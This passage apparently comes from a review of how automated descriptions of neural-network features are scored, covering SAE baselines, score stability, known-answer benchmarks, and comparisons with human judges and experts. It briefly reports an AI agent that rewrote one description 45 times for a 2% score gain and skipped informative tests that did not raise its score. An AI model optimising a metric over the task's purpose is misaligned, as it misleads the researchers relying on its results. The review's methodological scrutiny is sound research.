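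Korznikov and colleagues overstate some of these results when they say that the restricted SAEs match fully trained ones. Across all their comparisons, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in about two-thirds of the tests on concepts and on editing. Directions kept "close to random" could also move a lot. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, but it could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature that was originally at right angles to it, so these latents could have learned a good deal.

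A stricter limit is more informative. With a minimum similarity of 0.95, a direction could gain at most about 0.31 in the same situation, but the SAE still scored 0.64 on recognising concepts and 0.68 on editing. High scores on these tests therefore don't show that an SAE has found the network's own features. The relevant measure is how far it outscores its restricted versions.

### Repeating the score under other settings

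A score can also change because the investigator drew different excerpts or used a different explainer. Van der Ben and colleagues found that these choices can change scores more than the design of the SAE does. To check for this before comparing SAEs, they recommend scoring the same latents several times while changing one setting. The random draw of excerpts is a good setting to start with because it is easy to repeat and often affects scores the most.

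Their first measure is the one behind the stability figures for simulation, detection and fuzzing given earlier:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

If the variance between latents is 0.03 and the variance between repeated scores of the same latent is 0.01, the intraclass correlation (ICC) is 0.75. An ICC below 0.5 is treated as unreliable.

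The second measure tests whether the same latents come out on top. For the $k$ highest-scoring latents in two runs, $A$ and $B$, it is

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

divided by the value expected by chance. With 250 latents, two randomly chosen top tens would have an average $J$ of about 0.02. If the two runs share five latents, $J$ is 5/15, or 0.33, which is about 16 times the chance level. Van der Ben and colleagues ask for at least twice the chance level.

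A low value is harder to interpret when the setting being varied is the text collection, because a latent that responds to programming code should score differently on Wikipedia and on GitHub. However, the top ten latents also overlapped less than expected by chance between the Pile and C4, and specialised latents are unlikely to explain this because both are collections of general text. The collection also determines which latents the investigator can score. Requiring ten activating excerpts per latent removed 51% of the latents in one of the two models.

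Scores varied a lot even when the descriptions were nearly the same, so checking whether the descriptions stay similar can't replace scoring them again. A stable score also doesn't show that the scorer uses the description. Chen points out that a clue present under every setting adds no variation, so checking whether scores are stable can't detect it.

Van der Ben and colleagues used a single scorer and one layer from each model, so their figures may not apply to other scorers or layers. They ask researchers to report the text collection, the method for choosing excerpts, the number of draws, the explainer and at least one measure of stability, so that others can judge whether two published scores are comparable.

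### Testing what the description claims

A description such as "years between 2000 and 2003" covers every text that mentions those years, but a typical test includes few of them. Huang, Geiger and colleagues therefore built tests from the descriptions themselves in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). They tested 300 of the descriptions that OpenAI had generated with GPT-4 for neurons in GPT-2 XL, all with simulation scores of at least 0.8.

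For each neuron, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the description and put each one in a sentence. The researchers then checked whether the neuron was active on it. To find activations that the description missed, they searched a large text collection for strings that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the description covered them. They checked the resulting sentences by hand.

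The neurons were active on 64% of the strings that matched their descriptions (precision), and the descriptions covered 50% of the strings that activated the neurons (recall). The average F1 score was 0.56. A neuron described as responding to days of the week was inactive on "Thursday" in one sentence, and one described as responding to colour words was inactive on "magenta".

An overly broad description can easily pass the original test, which used five of the excerpts that activated the neuron most strongly and five random ones. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is active on "2000" but not on "2001", and has the description "years 2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random excerpts does is about 0.5%, so the description would almost always get a perfect score although half of it is wrong.

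Another test used a linear classifier to predict activity from several neurons with similar descriptions. The F1 score rose to 0.73 with 16 such neurons, but it was 0.69 with 16 randomly chosen neurons. The classifier could therefore have achieved most of that score even if the descriptions were wrong.

Their second set of tests asked whether the neurons affected the model's output in the way the descriptions suggested. One prompt has the form "The year after 2023 is", which the model should continue with "2024". The researchers patched in the activations that selected neurons had for the year 2000, and checked whether the answer became "2001". They used similar tasks for numbers, verbs and places, and chose the neurons in three ways:

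- **By description:** the neurons with the highest-scoring descriptions of the concept.
- **By activity:** the neurons that were most active on the relevant words and least active on other words.
- **At random.**

Neurons chosen by description did about as well as random ones on most tasks, but not on those involving numbers. Neurons chosen by activity did much better. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by activity accounted for 80% of the whole layer's effect.

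This is strong evidence against using the descriptions to decide which neurons to edit, but weaker evidence that the descriptions are wrong about what activates the neurons. Huang and colleagues found no task where changing a single neuron changed the answer, which suggests that the model spreads these concepts over many neurons. If so, even a perfect description of what activates one neuron might fail the test.

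The descriptions were also hard to test because they were vague. More than 30% contained the phrase "related to". One referred to punctuation that ends a sentence, "specifically periods", so it is unclear whether the neuron should respond to a question mark. Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal language, such as a programming language, might be better for descriptions that people intend to act on.

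### Using systems with known answers

Researchers can measure errors more directly by building a system whose correct description they already know, as Rott Shaham and colleagues did with the artificial neurons they used to test MAIA.

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) contains more than 2,000 such systems. Each is a function that an explainer can run on any input but can't look inside. About 1,000 take numbers and 1,000 take strings of letters, and some of these combine two operations or add noise. Others imitate parts of a language model, for example by returning a country's capital unless the country is in Asia.

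For functions on numbers, the explainer writes a program, which passes if its average squared error is less than a tenth of the true function's average squared output. For many of the other functions, the explainer writes a description, and a language model uses it to pick the function's real behaviour from three examples, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

The best agent in the original study failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Agents often found the general rule but missed details, such as an interval where the function behaved differently. The agents used language models from 2023, so the figure is a poor guide to current ones. But this kind of error also matters for real networks, where a description can be right on common inputs and miss an exception.

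*Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models* (2023) tested its method, SASC, on 54 artificial modules. Each module measured how closely a text matched a known phrase, such as "contains sarcasm". SASC summarises the short phrases that activate a module most, then scores the summary by generating text from it and measuring how strongly the module responds. These are the shares of known descriptions that it recovered, compared with a simpler method of summarising phrases:

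| Condition | SASC | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88% | 75% |
| Restricted text collection | 67% | 54% |
| Noise added to the module | 68% | 46% |

Many of the modules were easy, since the simpler method reached 75%. Atkinson and Feucht add that SASC searched for phrases in the same dataset that had supplied the known descriptions, which may have inflated its results. The study also found that descriptions with higher scores were more likely to be correct. This is the most direct evidence that a score measures what it should, at least for modules like these.

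For image networks, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, introduced a score and tested it on units with known labels. A program generates images from the description, runs them through the network and compares the unit's activations with those for a control set of ordinary photographs. One measure is the AUROC for separating generated images from control photographs by the unit's activation. The other is

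$$\text{MAD} = \frac{\text{mean on generated images} - \text{mean on control images}}{\text{standard deviation on control images}}$$

If the means are 6 and 1 and the standard deviation is 2, the MAD is 2.5.

A classifier's output units have known labels, because training assigns a class to each one. In ResNet18, the correct labels had an average AUROC of 0.98 and a MAD of 6.46. Randomly chosen labels had an AUROC of 0.47 and a MAD of −0.11, so both scores clearly separated correct labels from random ones. Kopf and colleagues also checked that generated images activated these units about as strongly as real photographs of the same class, and the generated images activated them slightly more.

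Output units are an easy case because each was trained to respond to a known label. Units in the middle of the network may have no short label, and the image generator may not be able to draw what they respond to. The score also doesn't measure whether a description is complete. If a unit responds to all dogs, the description "poodle" could score nearly as well as "dog", because every generated poodle would activate the unit.

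Researchers still use CoSy as a benchmark. *LINE* (2026) used it to evaluate a method that, like CoSy, generates images of possible concepts, in this case while searching for a description. A high CoSy score is less independent evidence for such a method than for one that uses only real photographs, because both the method and the score depend on generated images.

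## How automated findings compare with human explanations

For most real units, nobody knows the correct description, so researchers also compare automated findings with human ones. Some researchers give people and a language model the same task and check whether they do well on the same units. Others ask people to rate descriptions that a model wrote, or have people write descriptions and score those alongside the automated ones. Language models agree quite well with people when both do the same task. But in one study, descriptions by human experts scored far below the automated ones, and it is unclear whether the experts' descriptions were worse or the scoring was inaccurate.

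### Spotting the text that doesn't belong

Intruder detection tests whether a judge can recognise what a latent responds to without describing it. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose showed the judge five short excerpts, four that activated the latent and one that didn't, and asked for the odd one out. For a latent that responds to units of measurement, four excerpts might mention kilograms, tons, grams and days, while the fifth is about walking a dog. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

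The researchers marked the active tokens in each activating excerpt and a similar number of random tokens in the intruder. All four activating excerpts came from the same tenth of the latent's activation range, so the researchers could measure accuracy separately for strong and weak activations.

The published version covers 105 latents from a small language model. People found the intruder 64% of the time on average. They were right more than 80% of the time for a third of the latents, and less than 30% for one in seven. Claude Sonnet 3.5 usually did a little worse than people on the same task, and the rank correlation between its accuracy on each latent and theirs was 0.83. The 2025 preprint covered only 56 latents but had almost the same results. People were right 65% of the time, and the correlation was 0.85.

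A correlation of 0.83 is high given that each human score is based on only 10 to 20 sets of excerpts. If people's true accuracy on a latent is 64%, a score from 15 answers will typically be off by about 12 percentage points. In a smaller test on 40 latents, two people's scores had a correlation of 0.87 with each other, while Claude's had correlations of 0.86 and 0.69 with theirs. However, each latent in that test had only three to five sets of excerpts. The human judges all helped write the paper, so they knew the task well, and other people might do worse.

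Paulo and Belrose also compared people's accuracy with other judges and with other automated scores:

| Judge or score | Correlation with people's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, same task | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, same task | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, same task | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, same task | 0.52 |
| Example embedding | 0.78 |
| Fuzzing | 0.77 |
| Detection | 0.48 |

Llama-3.1-8B found the intruder only 27% of the time, so its scores were very unlikely to match people's. Example embedding is the text counterpart of the Machine Interpretability Score, using excerpts instead of images and a small text model instead of DreamSim. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.42 with people's until Paulo and Belrose tuned the small model on latents from another language model. Those latents had scored above 0.7 on both fuzzing and detection, so the tuned model may have learned some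 of what earns high scores on those two tests. Its scores correlate even more strongly with fuzzing scores (0.87) than with people's.

People and programs could also agree because they use the same irrelevant clue. Random marks may fall on an odd combination of words, which would let a person, Claude and a fuzzing scorer all spot the intruder. Chen's counting rule shows how much marks can reveal in fuzzing tests. Testing a similar rule on the intruder task would show how much of the agreement comes from the latents.

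### Applying the same description

Lasy and colleagues compared people with a scorer on a task that does involve descriptions. Their descriptions state when a language model sends a token to a particular sub-network. Two people and the scorer, GPT-5.6 Luna, each decided whether the marked tokens in 150 excerpts fitted the description, with six excerpts for each of 25 sub-networks:

| | Two people | A person and the scorer |
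|---|---|---|
| Same label | 80.7% (± 7.0) | 85.7% (± 5.0) |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.49 (± 0.17) | 0.60 (± 0.15) |

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both judges kept their usual proportions of "yes" and "no" but answered at random. If each judge answers "no" 75% of the time, they will agree by chance on 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of excerpts. An observed agreement of 80.7% then gives a kappa of about 0.49.

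The difference between the two columns is well within the uncertainty. Even if it were real, it wouldn't mean that the scorer understood the descriptions better than people did, because a more consistent judge would produce the same pattern. If two people each independently depart from a common answer on 10% of excerpts, they will agree with each other on 82%, but each will agree on 90% with a judge who always gives the common answer.

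These figures also don't show that the descriptions were right. People and the scorer might agree that a token doesn't fit a description, even though the model sent that token to the sub-network. The descriptions' average F1 score of 0.49 suggests that such mismatches were common.

### Rating descriptions that a model wrote

Paulo and colleagues asked people how well 81 descriptions fitted particular excerpts, using 700 excerpts in total and at least five for each description. The four possible ratings ranged from "not related to the text" to a description that accounts for the active tokens. These are the rank correlations between the average ratings and the automated scores:

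| Score | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Simulation | 0.60 |
| Detection | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 |
| Embedding | 0.32 |

Fuzzing also did much better than detection in Paulo and Belrose's comparison, in which people never saw a description. Embedding's weak result is a practical problem because Paulo and colleagues suggest using this score, which takes little compute, to separate bad descriptions from good ones. With a correlation of 0.32, that step would discard many descriptions that people would have rated highly.

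Noise in either set of scores lowers these correlations. A standard formula gives the size of the effect:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{R_{\text{people}} \times R_{\text{score}}}$$

The reliability of a set of scores is the share of their variation that would reappear if someone repeated the measurement. If the human ratings have a reliability of 0.7, even a program that perfectly predicts people's average rating over many repeated measurements can reach a correlation of only √0.7, or about 0.84, with those ratings. A correlation of 0.69 may therefore be closer to the maximum than it looks.

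In one of van der Ben and colleagues' tests, the reliability of fuzzing scores was only 0.16 when the researchers drew new examples. By the same formula, scores that noisy could not correlate above √0.16, or 0.4, with anything, yet fuzzing reached 0.69 and 0.77 with people. Its instability must therefore vary a lot between set-ups. The choice of latents may be one reason, since a sample that mixes very clear and very obscure latents will produce a more repeatable ranking.

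People usually rate a description of a unit by looking at the inputs that activate the unit most and judging whether the description fits. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen et al., 2025) points out that this procedure measures only recall. A label that is too broad, such as "animal" for a unit that responds only to spaniels, can therefore get a perfect rating, and adding raters doesn't fix this. Many automated measures have similar problems. When Oikarinen et al. made massive changes to the labels that record which inputs contain a concept, many common measures gave the same score as before.

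### A crowdsourced study of image labels

In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) designed a human study that also covers weaker activations. They estimated the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the described concept across 50,000 photographs, instead of asking whether the description fits the images that activate the neuron most strongly. This correlation is the average of $\bar{a}_i \bar{c}_i$, where $\bar{a}_i$ is the activation and $\bar{c}_i$ the concept label for photograph $i$, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The activations are easy to compute, but people have to provide the concept labels. Having them check every photograph would cost about $600 for a single neuron and description.

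A random sample doesn't work well because most concepts are rare. If 50 of the 50,000 photographs show a spaniel, a random sample of 180 has about a 16% chance of including one. The researchers therefore used SigLIP, the image-and-text model that also produces linear explanations, to estimate which photographs show the concept. They chose photographs mostly in proportion to the size of $\bar{a}_i \bar{c}_i$, the photograph's estimated contribution to the correlation. They spread a fifth of the sampling probability evenly over all the photographs, so those with inaccurate SigLIP estimates could still be chosen.

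The calculation corrects for this uneven sampling by giving less weight to photographs that were more likely to be chosen. If a photograph was 50 times as likely to appear as in a random sample, it counts for a fiftieth as much. This method needed about a thirteenth as many photographs for the same accuracy.

The other problem was that crowdworkers gave the wrong answer about 23% of the time. Among 1,000 photographs with one spaniel, a worker with that error rate would report about 230 spaniels that weren't there. The researchers had three workers label each photograph and used Bayes' rule to combine the answers. If $k$ of $m$ workers say that the concept is present, the probability that they are right is

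$$P = \frac{\beta(1-\eta)^k\eta^{m-k}}{\beta(1-\eta)^k\eta^{m-k} + (1-\beta)\eta^k(1-\eta)^{m-k}}$$

where $\eta$ is the error rate and $\beta$ is the probability of the concept before anyone looks. With $\eta$ = 0.23 and $\beta$ = 0.05, the results for three workers are:

| Workers who say "present" | Probability that the concept is present |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0.001 |

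A majority vote would have counted the second case as a definite yes. Combining answers this way cut the number of ratings needed to about a third. Together, the two techniques reduced the study's estimated cost from $90,000 to $2,160, which covered testing five labelling methods on 100 neurons from each of two networks.

The error rate is uncertain. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), an earlier version of the study, put it at 13%, based on five neurons with clear concepts such as lizards. The 23% comes from a later test with ten neurons. Much of the noise seems to come from the workers rather than from ambiguous photographs. Agreement among workers in the later test was 0.40 on a version of kappa for several raters, compared with 0.77 among three of the study's authors, who labelled photographs for the same neurons.

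Linear explanations did best on both networks, even though the study limited them to one concept per neuron. They were the only method designed to fit the whole range of activations. MAIA and another method based on a language model did no better than simpler ones such as CLIP-Dissect. This is consistent with the earlier finding that people preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's, because MILAN also scored below MAIA in the automated test used to select methods for this study. But all the labels predicted activation poorly. Even the best correlations averaged only about 0.2, so the labels accounted for about 4% of the variation in activation.

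The ranking depends partly on a model, SigLIP, as well as on human raters. For the main results, the researchers replaced the fixed $\beta$ of 0.05 with SigLIP's estimate for each photograph. SigLIP had also helped choose the linear explanations, so its mistakes could make those explanations score better. For example, if it confused huskies with wolves, it might label a wolf neuron "husky" and then make the raters' "husky" answers on photographs of wolves look more credible.

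With a fixed $\beta$, linear explanations still scored highest on both networks, but their lead over CLIP-Dissect was no longer statistically significant on either. On one network, the score for linear explanations fell from 0.245 to 0.102, and the score for CLIP-Dissect fell from 0.157 to 0.093. Oikarinen and Weng had developed both methods, so the study is not an independent test of either.

### Experts against the pipeline

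Parkhamchuk and Payne first looked for faults in automated descriptions. They used Delphi, the software library that contains Paulo and colleagues' pipeline, to describe 50 latents from Gemma-2-2B, and judged 19 of the descriptions inadequate. Seven didn't match the range of text that activated the latent, and seven described a latent's input when its effect seemed easier to describe. Three were unclear or too long, including one that used 89 words to say what a person said in 14. Only two were factually wrong, including one that referred to "short substrings" when the latent responded to tokens ending in "u".

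They then compared three sources of descriptions for 27 latents: Delphi, an AI agent, and human researchers who specialise in interpretability. The agent and the experts could both try out prompts and amplify a latent to see its effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the automated descriptions and also scored everyone's:

| Source | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
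| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The summary of their post compares the experts' detection score (58%) with averages over all three tests for the agent (82%) and Delphi (84%). The experts' average was 16 points below Delphi's, not 26. They were 27 points behind on detection alone and less than 2 points behind on embedding. Their disadvantage therefore comes almost entirely from the two tests in which a language model reads the description and applies it to excerpts. Their good embedding score is only weak evidence in their favour, since embedding scores agreed poorly with human ratings in Paulo and colleagues' study.

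Parkhamchuk and Payne argue that the experts' descriptions were more accurate but harder for the scorer to apply. The experts examined weaker activations, which make up more than 98% of the total and look much noisier than the strongest ones, and added qualifications to cover them.

One of their examples supports this explanation well. Delphi's description of a latent, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The expert's description, which covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. Delphi's high score implies that nearly all the activating excerpts contained "so far" and hardly any of the others did. The expert's description fits the same excerpts, so it would be wrong only about excerpts that contained "thus far" or "to date" without activating the latent, and those must be rare. A scorer that applied the description correctly should have given it nearly the same score.

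Another low score is harder to attribute to the scorer. An expert described a latent as responding to grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, and the description scored 30.5% on detection and 26.5% on fuzzing. A scorer that couldn't follow the description would have got about 50% by guessing, so this one must have tended to accept the wrong excerpts and reject the right ones. The scorer may have classified nonstandard uses differently from the expert, but the description may also have been wrong about ordinary cases. Parkhamchuk and Payne report that the description was accurate in manual tests, but someone who writes test sentences with a description in mind can easily miss the cases it gets wrong.

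Noisy activations do not appear to be the main reason for the experts' low scores. If they were, the experts should have come closest to Delphi on simple latents. Parkhamchuk and Payne grouped the latents by how much of their total activation fell on a single token. On the five simplest, the experts averaged 70.0%, Delphi 89.5% and the agent 91.6%. On the five most varied, the experts averaged 59.5% and Delphi 76.2%, so the experts were slightly further behind Delphi on the simple latents. This is weak evidence, because each group had only five latents and the experts may have added unnecessary detail even to simple descriptions.

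The experts and the agent also had different goals. The experts wrote descriptions to meet Parkhamchuk and Payne's criteria, such as covering edge cases and mentioning effects on the output. The agent could check its score as it worked, and it tried 45 rewordings for one latent in pursuit of a 2% improvement. It seldom amplified latents, because knowing their effects didn't raise the score.

People can write higher-scoring descriptions when they are trying to improve the score. In Choi and colleagues' study, an expert who could revise descriptions to improve their scores scored fairly close to the automated system. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions by Llama and Claude scored about the same as a human's.

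A direct test would be to have people apply both sets of descriptions to the same excerpts. If people did better with the experts' descriptions, the scorer was the problem. Another test would be to shorten the experts' descriptions without changing their meaning and score them again.

Parkhamchuk and Payne also suggest that all three sources may be close to a limit set by the quality of the SAE. The best score in each group fell from 91.6% for the simplest latents to 76.7% for the most varied, so some latents are probably harder for all three sources. But the experts' low scores don't support a limit, because the other two sources scored much higher on the same latents. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the best-scoring description also beat Delphi and the agent, although some of its advantage may have come from picking descriptions that scored well by chance.

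Results from other agents also suggest room for improvement. The agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* improved on one-shot descriptions for models in the same family. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* proposes that some features seem impossible to explain only because people and programs usually stop after one attempt.

### What should count as the standard

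Paulo and Belrose call human evaluation the gold standard and consider a language model's judgements valid only if they correlate strongly with people's. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues also call it the gold standard, although in their validation test SigLIP alone had only about 15% more error than their human study. Human performance is by definition the right standard for testing whether people can recognise what a latent responds to, but it is less clear why human judgement should settle what the latent responds to.

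In intruder detection, the latent's activations determine the right answer, and people scored 64%, whereas on the four-point rating scale a person's opinion is the right answer. The difference matters when a language model becomes better than people at the task. A model that found the intruder more often by noticing patterns people missed might correlate less well with them while being more accurate about the latents. Paulo and Belrose could treat agreement as a sign of quality partly because Claude Sonnet 3.5 usually did worse than they did.

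Random errors in human judgement are easier to deal with than shared ones, because they average out. If each worker is independently wrong 23% of the time, a majority of three is wrong about 13% of the time and a majority of nine about 3.5%. Adding raters doesn't correct a blind spot they all share. People reading relevance maps by hand missed the aeroplane classifier's use of the sky-coloured padding, and a vote among them would have confirmed the mistake. The Machine Interpretability Score's agreement with people doesn't rule out such a blind spot, because a program tuned on human judgements, such as DreamSim, may have it too.

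The opposing view is that a description should count only if it predicts what happens when someone intervenes on the network. Paulo and colleagues use both kinds of evidence and give two reasons for wanting causal evidence. Anyone who plans to steer a model needs to know how a latent affects the output, and, according to earlier work, causal relationships hold up better when the inputs change. An intervention can also reveal something every rater missed, as the edited aeroplane photographs did.

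But judges' errors can affect causal tests too. In both Paulo and colleagues' intervention score and Gur-Arieh and colleagues' output test, a language model judges whether the altered text fits the description. If the scorer in the 27-latent study did misapply careful descriptions, a similar judge could make the same mistake in these tests. Researchers' expectations also influence which effects they look for. Someone who expects a latent to promote feminine pronouns may count pronouns and never notice that it also changes verb tense.

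Bills and colleagues used a stricter test on neurons, which replaces real activations with simulated ones and doesn't need such a judge. Paulo and Belrose report that they tried this on latents in earlier work, with mostly negative results. This suggests that a description can be good enough to recognise a latent's activity without being precise enough to replace it. However, a language model still has to predict the activations from the description, so a poor result may be partly due to the model's errors.

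Accepting only causal evidence would also mean rejecting correct descriptions of latents that have little effect on the output. Such descriptions would still be useful to someone who wants to use the latents as detectors rather than to steer the model.

The standard for judging a description should depend on what it describes. A description of the text that activates a latent should be tested against the latent's measured activations on new text, including weak activations and near misses. Human judgements are useful here for checking whether a scorer applies descriptions sensibly. A description of how a latent affects the output should be tested by intervening on the latent. For example, one expert in Parkhamchuk and Payne's study wrote that a latent anticipates a next word related to applications. This description scored 55% on detection, compared with 85.5% for Delphi's description of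 the latent's inputs, but detection doesn't test a claim about the next word. A more suitable test would have been to amplify the latent and measure how the probabilities of such words changed.
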